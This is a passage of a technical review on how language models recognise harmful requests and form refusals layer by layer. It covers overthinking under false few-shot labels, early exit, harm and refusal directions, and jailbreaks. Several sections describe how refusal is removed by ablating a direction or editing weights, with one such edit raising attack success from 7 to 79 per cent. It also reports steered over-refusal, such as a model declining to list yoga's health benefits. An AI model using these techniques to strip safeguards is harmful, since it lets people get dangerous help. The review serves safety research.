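In GPT-J, dropping the last 12 layers raised accuracy by ten points on misleading prompts and lowered it by 1.5 points on honest ones. Removing late attention alone had nearly the same effect, while removing late MLPs had almost none. This fits the architecture, since only attention can carry a false label from an earlier example to the position where the model produces its answer. The pattern is weaker in GPT2-XL and barely present in GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three models, where none of the three removals changed accuracy by even one point with permuted labels. Stopping GPT-NeoX at layer 27 did beat the full model on 14 of 16 tasks, so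 some overthinking occurs there too, but the evidence that late attention is responsible comes mostly from GPT-J.

"Right midway" also overstates GPT-J's accuracy, because its error starts in the middle layers and the late layers make it worse. Without its late layers, GPT-J answered fewer than half the questions correctly, on a set of tasks that includes several two-way choices. The gap between true and false examples shrank from 28 points to 16, so more than half of it remained. This follows from how the critical layer is defined, since half the final gap is already present by layer 14 and the cut comes two layers later.

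The middle layers do contain some information about the questions, though. When the team relabelled film reviews with "A" and "B" in place of "positive" and "negative", stopping early no longer beat chance, so the intermediate answers had depended on the meaning of the label words. The prompt's wording also matters. With false examples, accuracy on the film reviews rose and then fell for ten of 15 prompt formats, but not for four others.

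In later work, the measured size of the effect varied with the lens used to decode the layers. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) applied two lenses to GPT2-XL on the same kinds of task and compared the best layer with the output. When the model sorted Wikipedia articles by topic after seeing false examples, the best layer beat the output by 19.2 points under the tuned lens and by 28.8 under a newer lens. With true examples, the lead was 2.9 points under the tuned lens and 18.0 under the newer one. A final layer can therefore do worse than an earlier one even when nothing in the prompt is misleading, so a lead for the middle layers does not prove that an attack has interfered with the late ones.

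### The heads that copy false labels

Each layer has several attention heads, which run in parallel and each assign their own weights to earlier tokens. An induction head finds an earlier match for the current text and copies what came after it. Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that do this with false labels and called them false induction heads. Such a head attends to the labels in the examples, attends most to labels that follow examples of the same class as the new question, and makes those labels more likely as the answer.

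They measured the first two properties with a prefix-matching score. Let $\mathrm{Att}^h(x, y_i)$ be the attention that head $h$ pays from the new question $x$ to the $i$-th label, and let $K$ be the number of possible labels. Then

$$\mathrm{PM}^h = \sum_{\text{same class}} \mathrm{Att}^h(x, y_i) \; - \; \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{\text{other classes}} \mathrm{Att}^h(x, y_i).$$

With three labels, a head that puts 0.6 of its attention on labels from the matching class and 0.2 on labels from the other two classes combined scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the classes scores zero. The team computed the scores on a toy task of sorting words into plants, sports and animals. In a prompt that labels vegetables as sports, a high-scoring head at "beet" attends to the label "sport" after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale". Scores were low in early layers and rose around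 the critical layers.

The team then zeroed the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1 per cent of the total. Averaged over the 14 datasets, this closed 38.9 per cent of the accuracy gap between true and false examples and lowered accuracy with true examples by 1.3 points. Zeroing five random heads did very little. The five heads were identified on a toy task, but zeroing them also worked on real tasks, which is good evidence for a general copying mechanism. Removing all the late layers closed only slightly more of the gap, about 42 per cent by the averages in the table. Zeroing the five heads helped less when the errors were less systematic, closing 31 per cent of the gap with random labels and 15 per cent when half the labels were correct.

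To check the third property, the team applied the logit lens to each head's output. The five heads raised the false label's score by 6.5 more than the correct label's, compared with an average difference of −0.04 for random sets of heads. The direction of this result is more reliable than its size, because normalising a head's output by itself inflates a contribution that is small relative to the whole residual stream.

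In the terms used for refusal, this is opposition, with the five heads as the opposers.

### Early exit with a guarantee

A fixed cut at layer 16 also discards whatever the late layers do well. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that instead decides whether to stop early for each prompt. The model exits at the first layer where its top answer reaches a confidence threshold $\lambda$. If no layer reaches it, the system answers the question without the context. The method doesn't allow exits in the first half of the network, because early layers are often confident and wrong.

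The threshold comes from a comparison with the same model answering without any context:

$$\ell_c = \ell\big(\text{early-exit answer with context}\big) - \ell\big(\text{full-model answer without context}\big).$$

If $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, $\ell_c$ is 1 when using the context turns a right answer wrong, −1 when it turns a wrong answer right, and 0 otherwise. A statistical procedure called Learn-then-Test uses a calibration set to find a threshold that keeps the average of $\ell_c$ below a chosen limit $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, using the context should cause a net loss of at most five correct answers per hundred.

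The limit held on eight few-shot tasks with four Llama models, and on a reading task in which some passages were misleading. There, the system fell back to answering without the passage for 3.0 per cent of misleading passages and 0.9 per cent of helpful ones. When it did this for a misleading passage, the answer without the passage was better 71 per cent of the time.

A limit on average loss is a weak safety guarantee. Suppose a model loses ten correct answers on 50 misleading prompts and gains eight on 50 helpful ones. The average loss is 0.02, well within the limit, even though a fifth of the misleading prompts worked. Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no strong guarantee for worst-case prompts. Someone attacking a chat model searches for those prompts, and they won't resemble the calibration set. The fallback would also be hard to copy, because the examples and the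 question are separate pieces of text in a few-shot prompt, whereas a jailbreak usually mixes the harmful request into the text that disguises it.

### When late layers are doing their job

The few-shot experiments count an answer as wrong if it disagrees with the real world, but GPT-J's final answer is often correct by the rule that the prompt demonstrates. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, illustrate this by giving Gemma-2-9B arithmetic prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=?", where the intended answer is 7. The model does ordinary addition first and applies the extra +1 late, and the readings for normal and shifted prompts separate noticeably after layer 25 of 42. Knocking out six attention heads reduced accuracy on the shifted task from 86 per cent to zero, and the model returned to ordinary addition every time.

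The layer-by-layer pattern looks just like overthinking, but here the late step is the skill the task requires. Ye and colleagues interpret the false-label results the same way, with the model classifying the text and then applying the permutation it learned from the examples. The same six heads help with simple ciphers and base-8 addition, so deleting heads of this kind to make a model more truthful could damage useful abilities.

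Late MLPs, as well as late attention, may cause overthinking. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy et al., 2026) tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on counting how many times a letter occurs in a word. The models did little better than chance, yet probes on the word's last token recovered the right count more than 80 per cent of the time at most layers. The paper attributes the errors to a few components in the last two layers, above all the final MLP, that suppress the correct count.

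The evidence for suppression is weaker than the evidence that the count is present. It tracks the probability of the model's answer minus that of the correct one, using only cases where the model ends up wrong, so the difference has to be positive at the end. If both probabilities start near zero and the wrong answer finishes at 50 per cent and the correct one at 20, the difference grows even though the correct answer has become more likely. The probes were also less accurate at the position where the model writes its answer, so part of the count may never reach that position, which would be disconnection rather than suppression.

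Sometimes the model never strongly favours the right answer at any layer. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct multiple-choice questions with and without a user's mistaken opinion. Without the opinion, a preference for the correct answer built up from around layers 16 to 19. With it, the model moved towards the user's answer over the same layers, without ever having strongly preferred the correct one. The opinion seems to have prevented a preference for the correct answer from forming, rather than overriding one as the title suggests. A jailbreak that worked this way would leave no refusal in the middle layers to recover.

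### Three predictions for refusal

If jailbroken chat models overthink as GPT-J does, three things should follow.

1. **The middle layers hold the right verdict.** On a jailbroken request, readings from the middle of the network should favour refusal, and readings from the end should favour compliance. A probe that detects harm in the middle layers isn't enough.
2. **Stopping early makes the model safer.** Cutting the late layers should produce more refusals of jailbroken requests. It should do so without many more refusals of harmless ones, and the replies should still make sense.
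3. **Removing a few late components restores refusal.** Some small set of heads or MLPs should act against refusal under attack. Removing them should bring it back, and removing random components of the same kind should not.

Attacks on language models offer some early support. In a preliminary test, Halawi and colleagues injected an instruction to abandon the task, and GPT-NeoX performed better when stopped at layer 20 of 44 than when run to the end. Belrose and colleagues could often detect such injections almost perfectly from how predictions changed across layers. Both results concern models that an attacker had diverted from a classification task, which is quite different from a chat model that forms a refusal in its middle layers and loses it by the final one.

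The main obstacle is that the right answer may come from a different stage of training. GPT-J learned in pretraining that a glowing review is positive, and the false examples add a late step that changes the answer. Models learn to refuse in later training, so with refusal the late step could be the one that adds the right answer. Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuned models learned a "wrapper" around an ability they already had. If refusal is a wrapper that the model applies in its late layers, early exit skips it and makes the model less safe. Three of the models that Halawi and colleagues tested were instruction-tuned and still overthought, but their task was again to pick a label.

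The form of the answer also differs. A few-shot classifier chooses one word from a short list, so even a rough prediction from an intermediate layer can be correct. A chat model chooses from its whole vocabulary and has to write a coherent reply, so a middle layer may hold a usable decision about whether to refuse without being able to produce the reply itself.

The copying mechanism may not apply to jailbreaks either, because false induction heads need false labels to copy. A jailbreak that fills the prompt with examples of compliant answers supplies something similar, but a fictional frame or an optimised string of characters does not. Each type of attack could act through different components and at a different depth, so evidence that late layers oppose refusal under one type is only weak evidence that they do so under the others.

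## Where harmful requests are recognised

Late layers can overwrite a correct judgement that a request is harmful only if the model formed it earlier, so explaining overwritten refusals requires knowing at what depth a model recognises harm. Zhou and colleagues gave the first detailed answer, placing recognition in the first few layers. This estimate is probably too early, because their classifiers could have told harmful requests from harmless ones by style. Later work also found that recognising harm and preparing to refuse are partly separate processes.

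### Three stages from request to refusal

Zhou and colleagues studied Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral, Vicuna and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They tested chat versions and base versions, which have been pretrained but not safety-trained. The harmful requests came from three public test sets, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the harmless ones. At each layer, the team trained two simple classifiers on the last token's vector, one linear and one a small neural network.

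Both classifiers did little better than chance on the vectors that enter the first layer. Their accuracy was close to 80 per cent one layer later and passed 95 per cent after a few more. They did about as well on base models as on chat models. Zhou and colleagues concluded that models learn to tell harmful requests apart during pretraining, and that safety training teaches them how to respond.

The paper studies the second stage with the logit lens. In Llama-2-7B-chat, early layers gave meaningless readings. From about layer 16 to layer 24 of 32, the readings were approving words for harmless requests and disapproving words for harmful ones. The paper calls these words "emotions", but its lists consist largely of pieces of replies, such as "sure", "glad" and "step" for harmless requests and "sorry", "cannot" and "illegal" for harmful ones. In the third stage, the last layers refine these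 words into the opening of the reply. Base models had no middle stage like this and gave generic words like "answer" for both kinds of request. The approving and disapproving words therefore look more like the start of a refusal decision than like recognition of harm.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how uniform the middle stage is. For each of $N$ harmful requests, they list the lens's $k$ top-ranked words at layer $l$. They count the number of requests, $f_l(t)$, whose list includes word $t$, and keep the set $T_l$ of the $k$ most frequent words. The consistency of the layer is

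$$C_l = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t \in T_l}\frac{f_l(t)}{N}.$$

With 100 requests and $k = 5$, counts of 90, 80, 60, 50 and 20 average 60, which gives a consistency of 0.6. Mean consistency over eight middle layers was 0.81 in Llama-2-13B-chat, which answered 1 per cent of jailbroken requests, and 0.25 in Vicuna-7B, which answered 65 per cent. Across seven models, consistency correlated at −0.81 with jailbreak success and at −0.52 with success on plain harmful requests.

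The −0.81 correlation overstates the relationship between consistency and jailbreak success, because it reflects a difference between two groups of models and disappears within each group. The three Llama chat models all had consistencies above 0.5 and jailbreak success below 5 per cent, while the four Vicuna and Mistral models had consistencies below 0.5 and jailbreak success of 48 per cent or more. (The paper prints one Mistral model's figures in the wrong columns, but its other results put that model in the second group.) Meta may have trained its chat models more thoroughly, which could have raised consistency and lowered jailbreak success without one causing the other.

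### What happened to the three stages under attack

The jailbreaks in these experiments used optimised strings, automatically rewritten prompts and nested fiction. Zhou and colleagues trained new classifiers to sort requests into jailbroken, plainly harmful and harmless, and by layer 5 the classifiers were at least 97 per cent accurate on every model. The pattern in the middle layers became less clear. In Vicuna-7B, "Sure" and "Step" replaced the disapproving words, while Mistral showed a mixture of both kinds. The Llama models mostly withstood the attacks. When a weak attack disturbed the middle layers of a well-defended model, disapproving words could become dominant again in later layers, the opposite of a late layer overwriting a refusal.

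Zhou and colleagues took the accurate early classification as evidence that the model still detects harm in jailbroken requests. But a classifier with a separate class for jailbreaks can learn to recognise them by surface features, such as a string of odd characters at the end, without using anything about harm. A better test would be to train the classifier only on plain harmful and harmless requests, then check whether it labels jailbroken ones as harmful.

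The team also intervened on the middle stage. As the model chose its first word, they replaced its last-position vector at around layer 23 of 32 with an average from five harmless requests. The share of plain harmful requests that got an answer rose from 11 to 79 per cent in Vicuna-7B and from 0.2 to 24 per cent in Llama-3-8B, but only from 0 to 2 per cent in Llama-2-7B. So in the first two models, much of the decision about how to open the reply is in that vector by layer 23. The swap replaces the whole vector, so it doesn't show that a jailbreak makes the same change.

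### What early classifiers may be reading

An appendix to the same paper contains the best reason to doubt its early-layer result. Zhou and colleagues trained their classifiers to distinguish the harmless requests written by GPT-4 from those written by Claude. Accuracy averaged 94 to 97 per cent across layers, even though the topics were very similar. When the team shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to about chance in most models and to about 67 per cent in the others, so memorisation can't explain the result. The classifiers had detected real differences between the two sets of requests, perhaps including length, since Claude's averaged 14 tokens and GPT-4's averaged 10.

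In the main experiment, the harmful and harmless requests also came from different writers. Differences between the writers could therefore have produced the 95 per cent figure, even in a model with no concept of harm.

The near-chance result before the first layer isn't very informative either. Every prompt in the chat format ends with the same template token, so the incoming vectors at that position are identical and no classifier could separate them. A single attention layer can then bring in information about the words of the request, which is enough for a classifier to separate the prompts by vocabulary.

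Wang and colleagues, whose probes mistook harmless rewrites for harmful requests, also compared probes across layers. On the datasets used for training, probes on the first layer of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models were already 94 to 98 per cent accurate. On an unseen set of harmful prompts, they caught only 23 to 33 per cent, while middle-layer probes caught 32 to 46 per cent and last-layer probes 34 to 43 per cent. Base and chat models showed the same drop. High accuracy in the first layers is therefore weak evidence that harmful requests are recognised there, although the middle layers seem to add information that carries over to new prompts.

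Probes are less reliable on harmless prompts that sound harmful. Wang and colleagues found that their probes flagged 40 to 80 per cent of the harmless questions in XSTest, which contain alarming words. Tsatsos kept the probe and the harmful prompts fixed and changed only the harmless prompts. The AUROC was between 0.94 and 1.00 with ordinary instructions, but fell to between 0.67 and 0.84 with harmless prompts that sound harmful. Much of the probe's ability to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones therefore comes from how the requests sound.

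The models can recognise harm when asked about it. Wang and colleagues asked three chat models whether prompts were safe, and the models correctly classified 96 to 100 per cent of the harmful ones. But the question may have prompted the assessment, and a model might not make the same assessment at the same depth while preparing an ordinary reply.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Because chat models refuse most harmful requests, a probe for harm may instead be detecting an upcoming refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) distinguishes the two by studying harmful requests that a model answers and harmless requests that it refuses.

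One study found that chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the request are missing, which suggested that refusal sometimes forms at those tokens. The study therefore compared the last token of the request with the last token of the whole prompt in Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 models. At each position, it located the cluster of harmful requests that the model refused and the cluster of harmless requests that it answered. It then checked which cluster was closer to the harmful requests that the model answered and the harmless requests that it refused.

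At the last token of the request, the exceptions (harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused) grouped by harmfulness. A harmful request that the model answered was still close to other harmful requests. At the last token of the template, the exceptions grouped by behaviour, so the same request was close to harmless requests that the model had answered. Zhao and colleagues also tested the neighbouring tokens, averaging over the middle layers. The last token of the request was the only one where both kinds of exception grouped by harmfulness in all the models.

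This design partly answers the objection about style. Models tend to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, but at the end of the request, these were closer to the harmless cluster than to the harmful one. A signal based only on alarming words should have put them in the harmful cluster.

The forum version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raises another possible explanation for the clusters. The later position might also encode harmfulness, but with errors, so that the model refuses a harmless request because it misjudges the request as harmful. Distinguishing between these explanations requires an intervention.

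Zhao and colleagues extracted a harm direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the template. In Llama-2 the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. Adding either direction to harmless requests made the models refuse, as one would expect if recognising harm normally leads to refusal. To separate recognition from refusal, the team used a "reply inversion" test. They followed each request with a question asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not, so that recognising harm called for an agreeable word. The table gives the typical answers from their conference slides.

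| Request in the question | No steering | Steering with the harm direction | Steering with the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" (direction added) |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" (direction added) |

The harm direction changes the answer as a changed judgement would. If it only promoted refusals, adding it to a harmless request would have strengthened "No". The refusal direction leads to "No" in both rows, so it seems to promote refusing words whatever the question is. Zhao and colleagues stress that it leaves the answer about a harmless request unchanged, but that is weak evidence by itself because the model was already answering "No". The harmful row is more informative because "No" is the wrong answer there.

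A forum commenter objected that "refusal" had changed meaning. In the ordinary steering experiments, it meant declining to help. In the inversion test, the plotted refusal rate counted the answer "No", which is a cooperative reply to the question, not a refusal to answer it. The commenter suggested that the test might therefore undermine the claim that this direction controls refusal. The team confirmed that the rate counted "No" answers and called "refusal direction" mainly a functional label. In their view, the direction makes the model produce words that express refusal, and the context determines which words. They expected that without the two prescribed answers, steering would produce a mixture of replies, including some refusals to answer.

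The objection bears on what the refusal direction represents, and the same question applies to the single direction that Arditi and colleagues found. The objection barely weakens the case for a separate harm direction, because that case rests on the switch from "No" to "Certainly".

When Zhao and colleagues applied the two-position comparison to jailbreaks, the refusal signal was low overall, but the harm signal stayed high for some jailbroken prompts. Over-refused requests had a low harm signal and a high refusal signal. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions left its harm signal largely unchanged. All three results fit disconnection. On Qwen2, a detector built on the harm signal correctly classified 75 per cent of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content.

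*HARC* found the same harm and refusal directions in five model families, but how separate they are depends on depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions are most alike around layer 12 of 32 and diverge mainly between layers 20 and 28. A probe trained near layer 12 may therefore respond to a mixture of the two.

Only some attacks leave the harm signal intact. At layer 27, persona role-play lowered the refusal signal but preserved the harm signal. Attacks that reworded the request lowered the harm signal, and attacks that disguised it as code lowered both. Writing style may explain part of this, because the harm direction came from one dataset of blunt harmful requests and another of ordinary conversations. A request written as code resembles neither, so a low score doesn't prove that the model failed to recognise the harm.

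### Different layers carry different kinds of harm

Models may represent harm with more than one signal, at more than one depth. Zhao and colleagues found that harm directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. In *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found differences between layers as well. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activations into many features that are easier to interpret, to see which features harmful requests activate in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

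At layer 3, the features mostly tracked words and local meaning, such as lying and spoofing. Layer 7 had features for concrete scenarios, including crimes and weapon-making. Layer 11 had more features for intent and deception, such as illicit requests and hiding evidence, and layer 15 had broad categories such as illegal activity and abuse. This sequence would explain why early probes depend heavily on vocabulary. But these are representative features from only four layers, so they don't show where each concept first appears or whether the model uses it to refuse.

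Li and colleagues also measured which layers affect safety in 18 languages, with 2,000 harmful requests in each. They scaled a layer's attention and MLP outputs up and then down by the same proportion, leaving the other layers unchanged. If $C^{+}_l$ and $C^{-}_l$ are the numbers of safe replies in the two conditions, the layer's sensitivity is

$$S_l = \left| C^{+}_l - C^{-}_l \right|.$$

A layer's sensitivity is the number of safe replies when it is strengthened minus the number when it is weakened, for example 1,900 − 1,700 = 200. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layer 8 was especially sensitive in many languages. Layers 12 to 14 mattered more for Japanese and Korean, and layers 18, 19 and 29 for Dutch. Summed across languages, sensitivity was highest at layer 8 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 19 of 36 in Qwen3-8B.

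These scores show which layers influence the reply, but a layer could do so by recognising harm, forming the refusal or handling the language. The formula can also miss an influential layer. If scaling a layer up and scaling it down each reduces the number of safe replies by 300, the layer's sensitivity is zero even though it clearly affects the replies.

The team used the scores to build a filter that removes training examples likely to weaken a model's safety. Combining several layers worked better than a single-layer method on three of four models. On Qwen3-8B, for example, fine-tuning on data chosen with the multi-layer filter produced 46.5 per cent as many harmful replies as fine-tuning on randomly chosen data, compared with 56.4 per cent for the single-layer method. On Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the layer-by-layer features, the two methods were about equal (31.8 and 31.5 per cent).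 The gain on the other three models is modest evidence that different layers contain complementary information about harm.

### How deep is recognition?

The layer at which harmful requests seem to be recognised depends on the measure, even when the model and prompts stay the same. Zhou and colleagues also plotted their vectors with t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions. In most chat models, a clear boundary between harmful and harmless requests appeared only after eight or nine layers, well after the classifiers had passed 95 per cent. In base models, the plots never separated the two classes well. A trained classifier can find a small difference that hardly shows in a plot, so base models match chat models at separating harmful from harmless requests only when classifiers are the measure.

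Harmful requests are recognised in later layers when the prompts are harder. *NeuroBreak* (2025) tested probes on requests that included attack-modified ones, and accuracy was as low as 76 per cent in shallow layers and peaked at 93 per cent in later ones. Tsatsos tested base models on raw text from XSTest and used the training prompts to select the best layer. The selected layer was typically at a relative depth of roughly 0.55 to 0.85, depending on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B it ranged from 12 to 23 as the training prompts changed, so the peak is broad. The best layer also isn't necessarily the first where harm is recognised.

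*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that the average projection of harmful prompts onto a harm direction rises continuously from layer 8 to layer 32, while harmless prompts stay near zero. By this measure, there is no layer where recognition finishes. But even as the projection grows, the signal's share of the vector can shrink if the rest of the vector grows faster.

In models of about 32 layers, it seems most plausible that the first few layers separate requests by words and topic, and that a representation of harm less tied to wording develops over roughly layers 8 to 20. Kompella and Mahajan's mid-network harm direction fits this range. The lower end is uncertain because the layer 8 that Li and colleagues point to may matter for reasons other than recognition. The upper end overlaps with the layers where Zhou and colleagues saw refusal words emerge, so recognition probably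 continues while the refusal is forming.

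## Where the refusal itself takes shape

Researchers can look for the depth at which a refusal forms by changing a layer and checking whether the model refuses, or by reading a layer and checking whether a refusal is already visible. The two methods give different depths. Changing a middle layer can trigger a refusal, but refusing words become readable only in much later layers. This may be because the middle layers hold only the information that later layers turn into a refusal.

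### One direction in 13 models

Most of this research builds on work by Arditi and colleagues, who computed difference-in-means directions for 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. This gave them one candidate refusal direction for each combination of layer and template token, so they needed a rule for choosing the best one.

The rule relies on a quick score for refusal. If $P_R$ is the total probability of the few tokens that usually open a model's refusals, such as "I" in Llama-3, the score is

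$$m = \log\frac{P_R}{1-P_R},$$

which is positive when a refusal is more likely than not. The team chose the candidate whose removal gave the lowest average score on harmful prompts, subject to three conditions. Adding the candidate had to raise the average score on harmless prompts above zero. Removing it had to leave predictions on harmless prompts almost unchanged. It also had to come from the first 80 per cent of the layers.

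| Model | Layer chosen | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 21 of 80 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3 70B | 25 of 80 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3 8B | 12 of 32 | 0.38 |
| Llama-2 7B | 14 of 32 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 7B | 14 of 28 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 7B | 17 of 32 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 2B | 10 of 18 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 14B | 23 of 40 | 0.58 |
| Yi 34B | 37 of 60 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 1.8B | 15 of 24 | 0.63 |
| Yi 6B | 20 of 32 | 0.63 |
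| Llama-2 13B | 26 of 40 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 72B | 62 of 80 | 0.78 |

Nine of the 13 directions came from a relative depth between 0.44 and 0.65, but the selection rules influenced these results. The team excluded the last fifth of the layers because removing a direction there might simply stop the model from writing words like "I". The experiment therefore can't show whether a later direction would have worked better, and the direction chosen for Qwen 72B is close to the cut-off at layer 64. In Llama-3 70B, the chosen direction barely passed the test on harmless prompts, with an average score of 0.13 compared with 7.7 in Llama-3 8B. Other layers may have had directions that removed refusal more effectively but failed that test.

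Removing the direction made the models answer many harmful requests. Editing Qwen 7B's weights so that the model could no longer produce the direction raised the attack success rate on HarmBench from 7 to 79 per cent. The edited Llama-2 7B answered 80 per cent of the requests without its system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), but only 23 per cent with it. Some models may therefore have other ways to reach a refusal. The edit had little effect on most tests of general ability, but it consistently lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

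Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Only the second experiment gives evidence about depth. In the first, the team removed the direction from all layers at once, which shows that the model needs it somewhere but not at which layers. In the second, they added it at a single layer, which shows that later layers can turn it into a refusal. This doesn't prove that the model normally forms its refusals there. Gemma's explanation about yoga also fits a direction that represents danger, and Arditi and colleagues say that their direction might represent "harm" rather than refusal.

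Later work has also challenged the idea that there is only one such direction. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) summarises two of these studies. Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent directions that control refusal, as well as multidimensional "cones" of them. Joad and colleagues extracted directions for eleven categories of refusal and found that steering with any of them was about equally effective, and that the choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased its refusal. Together with the separate harm and refusal signals that Zhao and colleagues found, these results suggest that refusal can be controlled from the layers in the table, and probably from elsewhere too.

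### When refusing words become readable

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, used the logit lens to find where refusal words appear in the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They studied 17 refusals of harmful requests, all beginning "I'm sorry, but I", and checked how highly each layer ranked "sorry" just before the model wrote it.

"Sorry" was the top-ranked word in none of the 17 replies at layer 18, in 14 at layer 22 and in all 17 by layer 23, a relative depth of 0.82. The word that begins the refusal itself, such as "cannot", ranked first in none of the replies at layer 18, in ten at layer 22 and in only 15 even at the final layer.

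These results show when certain words become the leading prediction in replies the model has already produced. Howard and colleagues caution that the results do not identify where the model makes a causal decision to refuse. By the time the lens is used to check for "sorry", the model has already written "I'm", so it has begun the refusal.

Howard and colleagues also trained a probe on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In seven models, it predicted whether the model would refuse with an AUROC of 0.992 to 0.996. The team concludes that the refusal precedes its wording. The information is present before the reply starts, but that isn't evidence that it forms in an earlier layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best layer for the probe was also layer 22.

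In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* that the direction whose removal best disabled refusal came from layer 13. Howard and colleagues' probe worked best at layer 24 of the same model. The exact gap means little, because both studies report the best layer for their method rather than the first that works. But it makes sense that the best layer for changing refusal comes before the best layer for reading it. A change at layer 13 can affect the 19 layers that follow, while a reading there can use only what the model has computed so far.

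If the logit lens shows no refusal words at a relative depth of 0.6 for a jailbroken request, a refusal may still be forming. Seeing "sorry" rank first at a depth of 0.8 and then lose its lead is much better evidence that late layers have reversed a refusal.

A refusal can also fail after it reaches the last layer, because chat models often choose each word at random according to its probability. Raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely words more likely. Howard and colleagues found that only 91.9 per cent of refusals survived on average at a temperature of 2.0. Depending on the model, 14.5 to 38.2 per cent of normally refused prompts received at least one coherent non-refusal in ten attempts. Researchers who compare middle layers with a randomly sampled reply could therefore mistake a chance result of sampling for the effect of a late layer.

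### From the request's content to the language of refusing

Khindkar and Povarova compared three depths in Gemma-2-9B-IT, a 42-layer model. At each depth, they used a sparse autoencoder to find the 250 features that responded most to harmful prompts compared with neutral ones. They then removed these features at that layer and gave the model 20 harmful requests. A language model judge rated each reply's compliance from 0 to 5 and classified the reply as a formal refusal, a deflection or neither. When no features were removed, all the replies were formal refusals.

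| Layer | Relative depth | Rise in compliance | Formal refusals | Deflections | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| 20 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| 31 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 75% | 15% | 10% |

The harm-related features had almost no effect at layer 9 but a clear effect at layers 20 and 31. The difference between layers 20 and 31 is too small to interpret, because the 95 per cent interval for layer 31 runs from 0.15 to 1.50.

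The leading features also changed with depth, from procedures at layer 9 (such as step-by-step guides, DIY and chemical reactions) to the language of refusing at layer 31 (including apologies and safety warnings). Removing the layer-31 features changed some replies from "I cannot provide instructions" to impersonal warnings that the request was dangerous. It also made the model reveal more about its hidden instructions, whereas removing the harm-related features at layer 20 did not. The layer-31 features therefore seem to help produce several kinds of refusal, whatever the topic.

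The layer-9 result may partly reflect the choice of prompts. The harmful prompts were mostly requests for instructions, while the neutral ones were factual questions, such as what the speed of light is. Features for step-by-step guides would separate the two sets even if the model had no concept of harm. Comparing the harmful prompts with harmless requests for instructions would test this.

Khindkar and Povarova also tested whether the direction at layer 20 affects the wording of a refusal. They computed the direction as Arditi and colleagues did and added it while the model was refusing to reveal its system prompt. The model kept refusing, but words and phrases about danger and harm rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Adding random directions of the same size gave 1.1 to 2.2. The word list includes stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the increase comes from more formulaic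 refusals. Still, the result suggests that the direction represents a reason for refusing as well as a tendency to refuse.

Adding the same direction at layers 25, 28 or 31 produced incoherent text at lower strengths than adding it at layer 20 did. Steering may therefore fail at late layers because too few layers remain to absorb the change, even if the late layers contribute to refusal.

### Patching a refusal into a harmless request

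The experiments so far mostly looked at the end of the prompt, but a refusal may start to form earlier in the text. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* tests this by patching between prompts that differ only in the harmful word, such as one asking how to make a bomb and one asking how to make a cake. Each patch covered one token position and three neighbouring layers, and counted as successful if the model then refused to help with the cake.

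Copying activations from before the harmful word had no effect, which is a useful check because the two prompts, and therefore their activations, are identical up to that point. At the harmful word, patches worked even in early layers, as expected, because an early patch in effect swaps the word "cake" for "bomb".

At the next token, patches did nothing in the early layers and had their strongest effect in the middle ones. The effect weakened over the following tokens and partly recovered at the last token of the prompt. The same pattern held on average over 40 pairs of prompts, and the most effective layer to patch was deeper for tokens further from the harmful word.

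A second experiment with 160 pairs compared patching the token after the harmful word with patching the last token. In Llama-3.2-3B, patching the token after the harmful word caused a refusal in more than 60 per cent of cases at the best layer, against about 30 per cent for the last token. When the team patched six tokens at once, patching at the last position caused slightly more refusals than patching after the harmful word. The prompts were short, so the larger patch at the last position probably also covered the tokens just after the harmful word.

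The team concludes that the model builds its refusal just after the harmful word, and that the signal is weaker by the end of the prompt. But a patch just after the harmful word could carry only the idea of a bomb, from which the model would then form the refusal. The experiment can't distinguish these two possibilities, because both end in a refusal. The team also acknowledges that its patches show which activations are sufficient for a refusal, not which components are necessary.

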